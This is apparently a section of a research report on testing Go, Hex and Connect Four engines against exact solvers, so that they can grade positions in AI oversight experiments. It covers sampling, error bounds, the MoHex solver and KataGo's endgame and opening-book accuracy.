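Kong and colleagues' Connect Four program did worse on randomly reached positions than on positions from its own games, so it would have looked much better in a test that used only positions from its own games.

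To find positions that their programs misjudged, Grupen and colleagues made the programs play their lowest-rated move on every turn. In 100,000 Connect Four games, this produced 52,768 different endgame positions in which the value estimate was badly wrong. The method finds weaknesses with little effort, but it gives no error rate because they recorded only the failures.

It also matters how far into the game the test positions fall. If a tester lists every variation from a starting position and the number of variations doubles with each move, about half of the listed positions come from the last move. The KataGo developers faced this imbalance when they chose starting positions for training on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that they made early positions more likely so that each turn number would come up about equally often.

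Positions with a settled result can make an engine look better or worse than it is. If the test counts only moves that change the winner, these positions are easy because almost any move keeps the win. If it counts lost points or lost winning chances, they can make a strong engine look bad. When Cerioli compared AI and professional Go players, the AI's error rate rose above 25–30% late in the game. After he cut each game off at the first position where one side's estimated chance of winning left the 10–90% range, the AI's error rate was 2.1%, less than half the professionals' rate. He used KataGo both to measure the errors and to set the cutoff. A test of KataGo itself should take the cutoff from the solver, because filtering by KataGo's own estimates would remove the positions where it is confident but wrong.

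An overall average can also hide a high error rate on one kind of position. In the queen-against-rook endgames, Leela's network without search erred in 0.15% of won positions and 2.0% of drawn ones, but draws made up only 3.4% of the set. It is better to sample several sets of positions and report each separately, split by stage of the game and by result. At least one set should come from small-board runs of the planned oversight experiment, with the same kind of agent choosing the moves, because the engine will be used to evaluate positions of that kind.

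### An example with exact solvers

Boige and colleagues' September 2026 study is a good model for such a test. They wanted to compare AlphaZero's way of training a game program with a simpler one, approximate value iteration (AVI). AVI trains a network to predict the best of its own current estimates for the positions one move ahead. The program then plays the move that leads to the position with the best estimate, without any tree search.

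| | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Positions for value error and regret | 1,500 from random play and 1,500 from near-optimal play | 445 from random play |
| Starting positions for whole games | 406, after four moves | 128, after two moves (64 won and 64 lost) |
| AVI training runs | 20 | 20 |
| AlphaZero training runs | 5 at each of five search budgets, from 32 to 512 visits | The same |
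| AVI's match score against AlphaZero at 512 visits | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Value error | AVI lower than every AlphaZero version | AVI lower than every AlphaZero version |
| Regret and game error rate | AVI close to the best AlphaZero versions | AVI lower than every AlphaZero version |

The match score counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In Hex, a score of +0.38 means AVI won 69% of the games. AVI used at most 49 network evaluations per move, compared with 512 for AlphaZero.

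AlphaZero narrowly won the Connect Four match, so anyone choosing an oracle by playing strength would have picked it. But when checked against the solver, AVI's estimates of who was winning were more accurate. To check whether this mattered in play, Boige and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's value estimates with AVI's and kept its move probabilities. With the same number of visits, this hybrid made errors in fewer games against the solver, in both Connect Four and Hex.

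They also ran matches in Othello and 9×9 Go, where they had no practical solver. There AVI's one-move lookahead lost to MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-type program, although AVI's value estimates again improved MiniZero's search. They point out that these matches can't show how far either program is from perfect play.

The training targets may explain part of AVI's advantage. A program that learns from final results, as AlphaZero and KataGo do, trains on a wrong value whenever a player wins from a theoretically lost position. In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions that were theoretically lost for that player (14%). The same problem could affect KataGo's estimates, though presumably less often because it plays much better.

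The test positions may have helped AVI as well. The main comparison used positions from random play, and AVI made random moves 30% of the time in training, so it had probably seen more positions of that kind. The hybrid's results are harder to explain this way, because its games started from openings and continued with ordinary play.

The Connect Four solver needs less than a second per position, so Boige and colleagues could balance each set of positions across six classes, based on how many moves the players had made and how many remained. The Hex solver, from MoHex, can take around a minute per position, so they used a single small set without classes.

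Their error margins show how much results vary when someone retrains the program and tests it on the same positions. A KataGo tester has one network file and wants to know how its error rate would change with a different sample of positions, which extra training runs can't measure.

### How many positions are enough

If an engine's true error rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent positions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who report series of operations without complications. With no errors in 300 positions, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 positions without an error. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%,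 and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

Only positions where an error is possible count toward $n$. Suppose an engine made no wrong moves in Boige and colleagues' 445 Hex positions. If half of those positions are lost for the player to move, the engine could have made a wrong move in only about 220 of them, so the limit is 1.4% rather than the 0.7% that all 445 would give. All 445 count when testing the engine's verdicts, because a verdict can be wrong in any position.

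The usual textbook margin of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors fails here. If the test finds no errors, the margin shrinks to zero, as though the engine had been proved perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests and found that even with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. For Kong and colleagues' 33 optimal moves in 56 random positions, the Wilson interval runs from 46% to 71%. This is wide, but it excludes the 78.5% that the program scored in its own games.

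All of these limits assume that the positions are independent, but positions from the same game are not. Two consecutive positions differ by a single move and usually contain the same fights. If the engine misjudges a doomed group as alive at move 20, it will probably still do so at move 30, and a tester who uses every position will count one error many times. Similarly, a game without such an error adds dozens of correct answers that provide little new information.

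A standard correction divides the number of positions by the design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026), a paper about a language-model benchmark, discusses in connection with repeated measurements:

$$1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of positions per game and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a game. If 300 positions come from ten games, 30 from each, and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8 and the positions are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. If the engine makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate is nearly 7%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent positions would give.

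Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for a reading test in which several questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions.

Miller's method estimates the correlation from the scores themselves, so it doesn't work when the engine makes no errors, because there is nothing to correlate. It also needs many groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. Taking one position from each game avoids most of the difficulty. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) did this for its Go tests, where each set had 100 starting positions from 100 different games.

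Separate games can still contain the same positions. In Kong and colleagues' 60 Connect Four games, the first error came on average around the second move, when the board was nearly empty, so many of the games probably repeated the same mistake. The tester should remove duplicates, including rotations and reflections of the same position. Running each of 60 positions five times still gives a sample of only 60 positions, so step 6 averages the runs first.

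### From single moves to whole games

A small error rate per move adds up over a game. If an engine has a 0.5% chance of throwing away a win at each decision, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 decisions is

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%$$

An engine that errs on 1% of its decisions would spoil 33% of its games, and an engine that made no errors in 300 independent positions could still have an error rate that high. The accumulation of errors over a game also explains how KataGo could choose an optimal move in 98.3% of one set of endgame positions but hold the win in only 90.8% of games from the same set, even with more visits in the games.

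The calculation assumes that every decision carries the same risk. If the risk is concentrated in a few difficult games, the same average risk spoils fewer games. Suppose nine-tenths of games carry no risk and the rest carry 5% per decision. The average over all decisions is still 0.5%, so the match rate is the same, but the engine now spoils only about 9% of games.

Playing whole games avoids having to assume how the risk of error is spread across the decisions in a game. To show from single positions that an engine spoils at most 5% of 40-decision games, a tester needs to show an error rate of at most 0.13% per decision, which takes about 2,300 independent positions without an error. By the rule of three, 60 independent games without an error support the same conclusion, and the engine makes about as many moves in those games (2,400).

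The relevant error rate depends on how the experiment uses the engine. If the engine plays a position out to determine the winner, its errors accumulate over the moves, so the experimenter needs the game error rate. If the engine gives only one verdict on a position, the oracle error rate applies directly.

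## Testing Hex engines against solved boards

Researchers give different figures for the largest board on which MoHex plays perfectly. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) puts it at 9×9. *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero* (Daliri, 2022) calls MoHex's play near-perfect up to 8×8. *Search and Learning Algorithms for Two-Player Games* (Gao, 2020) warns that games MoHex plays on 9×9 at about ten seconds per move may contain errors. These statements are compatible because MoHex combines a solver, which proves results, with a tree search, which estimates them, and the board, the time available and the settings determine which one chooses a move.

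### Virtual connections and inferior cells

Both parts share an exact analysis of the board. A virtual connection for Black is a link between two of Black's stones or edges that White can't break, even by moving first. A common example is the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them that each touch both stones. If White takes one cell, Black takes the other. A semi-connection is a link that Black can complete only by moving first. A link's carrier is the set of empty cells it depends on.

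Gao describes H-search, the algorithm that builds long connections from short ones:

- Two adjacent stones are virtually connected. Two stones with a single empty cell between them are semi-connected.
- If A is virtually connected to B, and B to C, and the carriers don't overlap, then A is linked to C. The link is a virtual connection if B is a black stone, and a semi-connection if B is an empty cell that Black still has to fill.
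- If the same two points have several semi-connections and no cell belongs to all of their carriers, the points are virtually connected. Any White move leaves at least one semi-connection intact, and Black completes it.

A virtual connection between Black's two edges proves a win for Black, regardless of whose turn it is. On a 3×3 board, a proof takes 34 positions without bridges and two with them. Any edge-to-edge connection that H-search finds proves a win, but H-search misses some connections, so MoHex can fail to detect a win.

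The second kind of analysis removes inferior cells, and Henderson extended its theory considerably. A cell is dead if its color can't affect the result. Black has captured a set of cells if treating them all as black stones doesn't change the result. A move is dominated if another move is at least as good. In one position with six stones, this analysis left only five moves to consider. The analysis never changes the game value, but it can remove winning moves, because a dominated move may also win.

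### The solver and the tree search

The solver uses proof-number search. For every unsettled position, it tracks the smallest number of positions it would still have to settle to prove a win, and the smallest number to prove a loss. Suppose Black has two possible moves, with two unsettled White replies to the first and five to the second. Black needs only one winning move, so the number for a win is two, the number of replies Black must beat after the first move. The number for a loss is also two, because White needs one successful reply to each move. The search always works on a position that counts toward both numbers.

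MoHex's solver also starts with a limited selection of moves. When 40 moves are unsettled, for example, it considers the 9 that look best and adds another whenever it refutes one. In Gao's tests, this cut the total time for all 8×8 openings from 12.2 hours to 4.7, and choosing the moves with neural networks cut it to 3.0. To prove a loss, the solver must still refute every move that the exact analysis has not removed.

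The tree search in MoHex 2.0 follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$(1-w)\left(Q(a) + c_1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}\right) + w\,R(a) + c_2\,\frac{\rho(a)}{\sqrt{N(a)+1}}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result after the move, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to that move, and $N$ is the number of visits to the current position. $R(a)$ is a similar average that also counts games in which the same player made the move later, which helps when the order of moves matters little. The weight $w$ changes during the search, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. In MoHex 2.0, $\rho(a)$ comes from local patterns. MoHex-CNN gets it from a neural network, and MoHex-3HNN also uses a network's value estimates in place of quick playouts.

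### Which part chooses the move

Before it searches, MoHex looks for a winning connection in the current position and plays it if there is one. Otherwise it starts a tree search. According to Daliri, the solver is off by default and runs only if the user assigns it at least one thread. When the search time is up, MoHex plays the solver's move if there is one, and otherwise the tree search's move. The tree search almost never proves a win that the connection analysis missed.

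| Board | Time the solver needs | Likely source of a move at ten seconds per move, with the solver on |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | Under 0.02 seconds for each winning move in ten random positions that Daliri plotted | Solver |
| 7×7 | Less than a minute on average for most positions, according to Boige and colleagues | Solver in many positions, search in the harder ones |
| 8×8 | 22 seconds to 92 minutes per opening on one thread, in Gao's tests | Search at the start, solver soon afterwards |
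| 9×9 | Up to a month for one opening in 2010 | Search in the opening, solver later |
| 11×11 and larger | No solved openings | Search until well into the game |

The claim that MoHex plays perfectly up to 9×9 is true of its solver when the solver has enough time. With the solver off, the tree search chooses the move on every board unless the connection analysis has already found a win. An experimenter who uses MoHex as an oracle should record which part of the program produced each verdict, because only some of the verdicts will be proofs.

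### MoHex as the standard of perfect play

Jones studied how the computation needed to play Hex well grows with board size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated 2,800 snapshots of them by playing them against one another. Elo ratings are relative, so the scale needs a fixed point. Jones treated MoHex as perfect, set its rating to zero on every board, and had the best networks play 128 games against it. They scored about even, and he concluded that they were on par with perfect play.

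Between a floor near random play and a ceiling at zero, the best rating for a given amount of training follows

$$\text{Elo} = 510\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $n$ is the board size. Adding a row and a column costs 430 points, and it takes $10^{430/510} \approx 7$ times the computation to win them back. This is the basis for Jones's result that the computation needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each step in board size.

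Games between networks can't connect the ratings on different boards, so the sevenfold figure depends on MoHex being equally close to perfect on all of them. But if MoHex were perfect on 3×3 and fell steadily further short on larger boards, up to 100 points on 9×9, the factor would still be about 7.5. The growth rate could therefore be about right even if the claim that MoHex plays perfectly is false.

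### What an even score can show

Jones left out the swap rule and had each side play Black, who moves first, in half the games. The first player can always win from an empty board, so two perfect players would each win every game as Black and finish even. But two equally weak players would also finish even, so an even score against MoHex supports the claim that the networks play perfectly only if MoHex is already known to be perfect.

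Even then, only the 64 games a network plays as Black can show its mistakes, because White starts in a lost position. If a network won all 64, the 95% upper limit on its game error rate would be 4.6%, assuming independent games. MoHex defends a lost position in those games, so its solver does not help it provoke mistakes.

Jones also describes a rating of −50 as almost equal to perfect play. A network with this rating scores about 43% against the zero-rated player. A perfect opponent wins every game as Black, so the network can win only the half of its games that it plays as Black. It therefore wins 86% of those games and loses 14%, all of which perfect play would have won. An even score in 128 games can't rule out such a network, because the score's 90% interval also extends down to about 43%. To distinguish the network from a perfect one, a tester has to report the results for each color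 separately.

The number of different games may be much smaller than the number played. When Daliri had a trained program play MoHex 500 times with each color on 6×6, only 36 games with one color and 39 with the other were distinct. Each game began with a random opening move, and a 6×6 board has 36 possible opening moves, so the two programs probably played almost the same game each time an opening was repeated. On 8×8, 249 and 219 games were distinct. Games that all start from an empty board may vary even less.

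### Defeats that prove errors

A match score below 50% can prove that an engine makes mistakes, although an engine that scores 50% may make them too. Suppose two programs play every starting position twice, switching sides between games. Each program then has a won position in exactly one of the two games, so a perfect player scores at least 50%. If an engine scores $s$, it has won at most a share $2s$ of the games that it started in a won position, so it has lost at least $1-2s$ of them. This gives a minimum game error rate without a solver, so it also works on unsolved boards.

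*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) reports matches between MoHex 1.0 and Expert Iteration, a program that learned Hex from self-play. Gao tested later versions of MoHex against neural-network players in matches that covered every opening from both sides.

| Board | MoHex version and settings | Opponent | MoHex's score | Won starts thrown away, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
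| 9×9 | 1.0, 10,000 simulations | Expert Iteration | 24.7% | 51% |
| 9×9 | 1.0, 100,000 simulations | Expert Iteration | 40.7% | 19% |
| 9×9 | 1.0, 4 seconds per move, solver on | Expert Iteration | 44.4% | 11% |
| 9×9 | 2.0, 10,000 simulations | Gao's three-head network, 800 simulations | 8.4% | 83% |
| 13×13 | 2.0, 10 seconds per move | MoHex-3HNN | 17.6% | 65% |
| 13×13 | CNN, 10 seconds per move | MoHex-3HNN | 26.5% | 47% |

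The limits for Expert Iteration assume the programs switched colors equally often. The limit with the solver on is also close enough to zero that chance could explain part of it. Gao's 9×9 result is much clearer. Solvers have proved the winner of every 9×9 opening, yet MoHex 2.0 at its default settings lost at least five-sixths of the games it could have won.

This is hard to reconcile with Jones's even scores unless the conditions differed. Jones may have run MoHex with the solver on or given it more computing time. Starting from an empty board is also easier for Black, who can choose a strong opening, whereas Gao's matches included openings that are much harder to play correctly. Oversight experiments often begin from varied positions, so Gao's matches are probably the better guide for them.

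### MoHex on boards beyond the solver's reach

At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, MoHex won all six of its games on 11×11. *MoHex Wins Hex Tournament* (Arneson, Hayward and Henderson, 2009) reports the developers' analysis of the games, which found that the opponent had been winning at some point in three of them. Against the program Six, MoHex missed a winning move at move 38. Six then missed its own winning move, and MoHex's solver found a win at move 40. The program YOPT had a winning position in both of its games against MoHex before it blundered.

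These counts are minimums because the analysis could not detect mistakes made before the first position in each game with a known winner. Across the tournament's twelve games, that position came between moves 19 and 48. A perfect tournament record on 11×11 was therefore compatible with at least one clear blunder in six games and an unknown number of earlier ones.

Later versions were much stronger, and MoHex programs won every Olympiad Hex tournament on 11×11 and 13×13 from 2009 to 2018, but only against other programs. Jones dates the first computer play above human level on large boards to 2020. Gao collected 620 games played up to December 2018 by Maciej Celuch, presumably the strongest human player, and Celuch had lost none of them. Polygames then won the Olympiad titles on 13×13 and 19×19 in 2020, and Ultron won on 11×11, 13×13 and 19×19 in 2021. So on 11×11 or 13×13, an experimenter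 can't assume that a MoHex verdict is better than a top human player's, let alone correct, until the solver has confirmed it.

### A test suite made of solved positions

Daliri used MoHex's solver to build a test that doesn't depend on match results. He was training AlphaZero-type programs with OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source game library, and wanted a faster way to grade them than playing 1,000 games against MoHex.

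1. He collected the distinct games from the matches described above and extracted every distinct position.
2. He had the solver determine the winner after every legal move, starting with the fullest boards so that it could reuse those answers for earlier positions.
3. He removed positions without a winning move, and most of those with many.
4. He sorted the rest by the number of stones on the board and chose the positions in each group whose winning moves took the solver longest to prove.

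MoHex has a command that lists winning moves, but the list can be incomplete, probably because the program prunes moves it doesn't need for a proof. The second step keeps testers from using this list as the answer key and counting some winning moves as errors.

| | 6×6 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct games | 75 | 468 |
| Distinct positions | 1,344 | 10,547 |
| Legal moves checked | 33,752 | 495,854 |
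| Positions in the final test | 200 | 500 |
| Best match rate after ordinary self-play training (Black to move, White to move) | 85%, 89% | 48%, 52% |
| Best match rate after training with forced openings | 100%, 100% | 73%, 76% |

The third step makes the test much harder to pass by luck. Before this step, the won 8×8 positions had an average of 19 winning moves out of roughly 47, so a random mover would have scored about 40%. The final 8×8 positions have two to four winning moves, so a random mover would score about 4% to 9%. Daliri left out 8×8 positions with a single winning move because that move is often obvious.

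With forced openings, the programs started their training games with one to three preset moves, including bad ones. A program that learns only from the moves it would choose rarely encounters the positions that follow a mistake, and Daliri suggests this is why ordinary training did worse. The same weakness would matter in an oversight experiment where an agent makes bad moves on purpose.

The match rates don't estimate how often these programs err in ordinary play, because Daliri deliberately chose hard positions. They are also the best results from about 100 snapshots per program on 6×6 and 200 on 8×8, so luck has raised them somewhat. On 6×6, the program with ordinary training finished at 77% and 80%, well below its best scores. The 200 positions for 6×6 come from only 75 games, so they aren't independent. Still, the suite finds errors that could go unnoticed when a match ends even, and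 it took a twentieth to a thirtieth of the time that matches took. Running it on MoHex with the solver off would show how often the tree search and the connection analysis find a winning move.

### How accurate the networks are on 9×9

Gao also tested networks of the type used in MoHex-3HNN directly against proved values. He generated 8,485 random 9×9 positions and labeled them with the solver. A second set had 149,362 positions from games MoHex 2.0 played against itself. The recorded results of those games may differ from the game values.

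Gao plotted the mean squared error of the value estimates, which gives only a loose upper limit on the oracle error rate. With game values of +1 and −1, an estimate with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the oracle error rate can't exceed the mean squared error. A mean squared error of 0.3 could mean that up to 30% of the verdicts are wrong, but it could also come from a network that gets every winner right with values of only about ±0.45.

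Gao also used the solved positions to compare an ordinary two-head network with a three-head network, which adds an estimate of the value after each possible move. The three-head network won most of their matches but was no more accurate on the solved positions. Gao suspected a term in its training that treated every move played as the best one, even though the program had chosen many of those moves partly at random. When he removed the term, the value errors fell on both test sets.

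## Testing KataGo on exact endgames and small boards

Go has been solved only on boards of up to 30 points, and KataGo has trained on few boards that small, if any. To compare KataGo with exact answers on board sizes it has trained on, a tester has to start late in the game, as Husna and Müller did with endgames on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards. KataGo's opening books for small boards are weaker evidence because most of their verdicts are unproved, but their makers recorded how often a very long analysis overturned the verdict of an ordinary search.

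### Endgames with exact answers

Husna and Müller took 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Berlekamp and Wolfe that applies combinatorial game theory to the endgame. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a White move that gives up even one point loses the game. People find such positions hard too. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), a longer version of the study, recounts that Berlekamp beat a Japanese champion from an endgame he had set up, then swapped sides and won again.

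The solver can treat fights separately only if it can prove that the stones between them are safe, so Müller had redrawn the problems with safe stones around each fight, without changing what the fights are worth. Husna and Müller had the solver play both sides of nine redrawn problems and saved the positions along the way, which gave them 126 more tests. They got another 371 the same way from simplified versions of problem C.11, a 19×19 board with 29 separate fights. In each version, some of the fights are already settled.

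To find an optimal move, the solver calculates each move's incentive, which is the improvement the move makes in its own fight. Some pairs of incentives can't be ranked. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, its move is optimal and the solver can stop. Otherwise, it searches among the leading candidates.

KataGo played under Japanese rules with two networks, a strong one rated about 13,500 Elo on the project's own scale and a weak one rated about 7,100. The table gives match rates averaged over five runs.

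| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Redrawn problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Positions from nine redrawn problems | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| Positions from simplified C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

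With the same network and the same number of visits, KataGo missed about a quarter of the 22 original problems and almost none of the C.11 positions. Most of the original problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the two larger sets often have between four and ten. Positions in the larger sets also get easier as each game goes on and fewer points remain open. When Husna sorted positions by the number of unsettled points, the strong network with 100 visits made no mistakes in the small endgames and only a few in the large ones.

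A comparison of incentives also suggests that forgiving positions account for much of the 99.7%. In 345 of the C.11 positions, one incentive is at least as good as all the others. The strong network with 100 visits chose an optimal move in all of them, but it chose a move with the best incentive in only 73.8%. In the rest, it chose a locally inferior move that was still optimal in the full position.

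Since the players alternate, about half of the positions in the two larger sets must have Black to move. Black is losing all of them, so a wrong move by Black can increase the margin but not change the winner. The one C.11 position that neither network solved at any number of visits has Black to move. In a match from such a position, KataGo's mistake turned a loss by half a point into a loss by a point and a half. An experimenter who only needs the winner can ignore these errors, but they still lower the match rate.

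### When more visits don't help

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The strong network's running time for the 126 positions rose from about a minute to nearly five hours. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the original and redrawn problems at 102,400 visits. The strong network's match rate rose at first and then fell.

Some of this fall could be noise. Each problem in a set of 22 is worth 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs, presumably on the small sets. But in two of the problems, more visits did not fix the search's failures.

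The original problem C.3 has a single winning move, K1:

1. The network gave a high probability to J13, a losing move. The search lowered J13's estimate as it went on.
2. The estimate for K1 rose for a while and then fell again.
3. F11, another losing move, started with a low probability and gradually became the engine's first choice.
4. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11. Searches of more than 200,000 visits still didn't choose K1.

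Throughout, KataGo put White's winning chances below 40% after each of these moves, including K1. White is actually winning, so KataGo misjudged the position as well as choosing the wrong move. An experimenter who asked only who was ahead would have got the wrong answer, and a longer search would have made that answer look more reliable.

The redrawn problem C.11 has four winning moves: G13, L4, P9 and Q17. At first the search visited them less often than several losing moves. From about 1,600 visits, P9's estimate improved and KataGo chose it. With more visits, P9's estimate dropped and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. KataGo gave high winning chances to both winning and losing moves, so the search had little basis for choosing between them.

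KataGo correctly judged that White was winning here but chose the wrong move, C5. It also rated the position after C5 as good for White, although White is no longer winning. An experimenter who asked for a verdict on that position would probably have got a wrong one.

The study measured how often KataGo chose an optimal move, so the 98.3% does not estimate how often its verdicts are correct, even for endgames like these. Husna and Müller suggest measuring errors in the reported winning chances as future work.

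### Playing the endgames out against the solver

In a separate experiment, KataGo played White against the solver from 120 of the 126 positions, leaving out endgames with fewer than five unsettled points. It held the win in 109 games (90.8%). From the C.11 positions, it won all 333 games. When the solver played White, it won every game in both sets. Husna and Müller report that KataGo's search used 500 visits in these games, but Husna's thesis gives the same results with 100 visits.

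KataGo lost one of the games from a simple 9×9 endgame. Husna thinks long corridors (narrow strips of open territory) may be responsible, because several moves along them have nearly the same value. Husna and Müller add that the network has not learned the right order of these values and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

KataGo lost eleven games, although it got only about two of the 126 positions wrong in an average run. Errors add up over a game. The starting positions are also successive positions from the same nine games, so a few misjudged fights could explain all the losses.

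These endgames are a harsh test in one way, because the smallest slip changes the winner, while in most games the leader can lose a point or two and still win. An experimenter who picks close positions so that the overseer can't easily guess the winner should expect error rates closer to those on the original problems. The study also leaves out openings and large middle-game fights, because the solver can't handle them.

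### The age of the network

The strong network dates from spring 2023, so it can't have been one of the best available in October 2022, as Husna describes it. KataGo's training site added the first network of this type in the main run on March 4, 2023, according to its update log. A forum thread, *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, includes a test of the strong network's file from May 16, 2023.

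The project has since moved to larger networks, first in May 2024 and again in April 2026. No one appears to have published a test of either against an exact Go solver. Both should beat the 2023 network in games and, judging by the gap between the weak and strong networks in the table, would probably solve more of the endgames too. It is not known whether they find K1 in problem C.3. A tester with the solver and a graphics card could rerun the basic test in minutes, and should do so before using the 2023 figures for a current network.

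### How often KataGo trains on each board size

KataGo can play badly on a small board because few of its training games used that size. In the 2019 run, Wu drew each training game's board size at random from 9×9 to 19×19, with weights that increased from 1 to 11 so that larger boards got more games. Wu tripled the weight of 19×19 to 33 because people mostly play on that size, and it rose to 55 and then 110 during the run.

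| Weight of 19×19 | Share of games on 19×19 | Share on 13×13 | Share on 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 37.5% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| 55 | 50% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 110 | 67% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The next run ended in June 2020 and included boards as small as 7×7. In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, KataGo's author, posting as lightvector, estimated that the run had roughly ten times as many games on 19×19 as on any other size. In another thread, *Perfect komi on 7x7 Go, Japanese rules*, lightvector put 7×7 at a "tiny percent" of the games. KataGo's *Training Games for kata1-b40c256-s7943570176-d1926583660* (2021), a list of games from the current run, includes an 8×8 game and a 13×14 game. The project does not appear to have published the exact share of games on each board size for this run.

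All the boards in these accounts are larger than any with a proved value. If KataGo makes mistakes on 5×6, a tester can't tell from the mistakes alone whether the game is hard or the board is unfamiliar to KataGo.

The blog post *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo* follows an optimal game on 5×5 after Black opens at C2, which leads to a 3-point win. KataGo ranked most of the moves played first but several second, sometimes because an equivalent move came first. At move 4, it rated a different move 1.5 points better, although both moves led to the same 3-point result. At move 6, it ranked E2 above the optimal B2, but a longer search reversed the order. The post suggests that KataGo needs the extra search because it never really trained on such small boards.

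KataGo can still play well on board sizes it rarely trains on, because small boards take less training to learn and much of what it learns on one size applies to others. lightvector also points out that a half-point change in komi affects KataGo's results against itself more on smaller boards, and this effect grows smoothly from 19×19 downward. If KataGo played much worse on the rarer sizes, a half point should decide fewer games there, and the trend would break just below 19×19.

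But KataGo can still improve a lot on a board size it already plays well. In 2023, its developers used three home graphics cards to train a separate network for several months on almost nothing but 9×9 games. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, this network sometimes rated up to 200 Elo above the main networks in fast 9×9 games. It probably also has blind spots of its own, so it may do worse than the main networks in a small share of 9×9 positions. An experimenter who plans to grade on 9×9 should test both this network and the main one.

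### How the opening books grow

An opening book is a tree of analyzed positions starting from the empty board. The KataGo project has published books for 7×7, 8×8 and 9×9, and a contributor, Friday9i, made others for 6×5, 6×6, 7×5 and 8×5 using a network adapted to small boards. Each size has one book under Tromp–Taylor rules and one under Japanese-like rules.

KataGo's opening-book site describes how the 7×7 books grew. In each round, the program did the following:

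1. It picked up to 64 positions in the tree to extend. The choice depended on the network's move probabilities, the current estimates, the number of moves already in the book and rough measures of uncertainty.
2. It searched each of these positions with about 15,000 visits, treating every move already in the book as illegal, and added the best move it found.
3. It banned the new move too and searched again with about 7,500 visits. This updated the estimates for the moves still outside the book.

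The program repeated this many thousands of times. Every thousand rounds took up to 1.4 billion visits.

The bans counter a weakness of ordinary search, which can take thousands of visits to return to a move that the network gives a low probability. Once the more likely moves are in the book, the next search spends all its visits on the others. If one of those is the only move that refutes the opponent's play, the program has a good chance of finding it.

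People also made the program search more deeply into lines from earlier human analyses and into difficult refutations. For 7×7, each rule set's book also had to include the positions from the other's book, because a line that matters under one rule set may be one point away from mattering under the other.

KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a position close to the best lines in which Black has two candidate moves. Under Japanese rules, Black wins by 8 with either. Under area scoring, one of them lets White turn the left side of the board into a seki in which White has two eyes and Black has none. Area scoring counts White's eyes as points, so Black wins by 7 instead of 9. KataGo's live search misjudged this line, and the book's repeated searches found and corrected the error.

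Checking KataGo's live search against a book compares the engine with a much more thorough version of itself. When the book contradicts the live search, the live search was probably wrong. The two may also share a mistake, because the network that guides the live search also evaluates the positions at the ends of the book's lines. The number of corrections is therefore roughly a minimum for the number of errors the live engine makes.

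### From 7×7 to 9×9

According to the site, the 7×7 books may be close to optimal but almost certainly contain some wrong evaluations. As the books grew to 50 times their earlier size, KataGo's evaluations of the main lines hardly ever changed in the first five to seven moves. The corrections were all in side lines, or deep in main lines where another move worked just as well.

KataGo also corrected the human analysis of 7×7 under Japanese rules. Human analysis and KataGo both give Black a win by 9 under area scoring. Most people had thought the margin was also 9 under Japanese rules, until lightvector reported in a 2020 thread that KataGo's analysis gave 8. The difference comes from a White stone that cuts into Black's territory. Black can capture it, but the simplest capture lets White make a second cut later that would otherwise fail. Another poster in the thread reported that Li Zhe,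 a professional player whose analysis had given 9, had accepted the correction.

KataGo needed a lot of search to reach this result. For one White alternative in the same opening, its estimate swung widely over the first 200,000 playouts and gave Black a 93% chance of winning at a million. An experimenter who ran KataGo at a few thousand visits might have got either answer, even on 7×7 and within the first few moves.

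The books are also less reliable for the kinds of positions that oversight experiments tend to produce. When the 7×7 books came out, lightvector warned in *KataGo 7x7 Opening Books* of high uncertainty away from the main lines, particularly after both sides have made mistakes.

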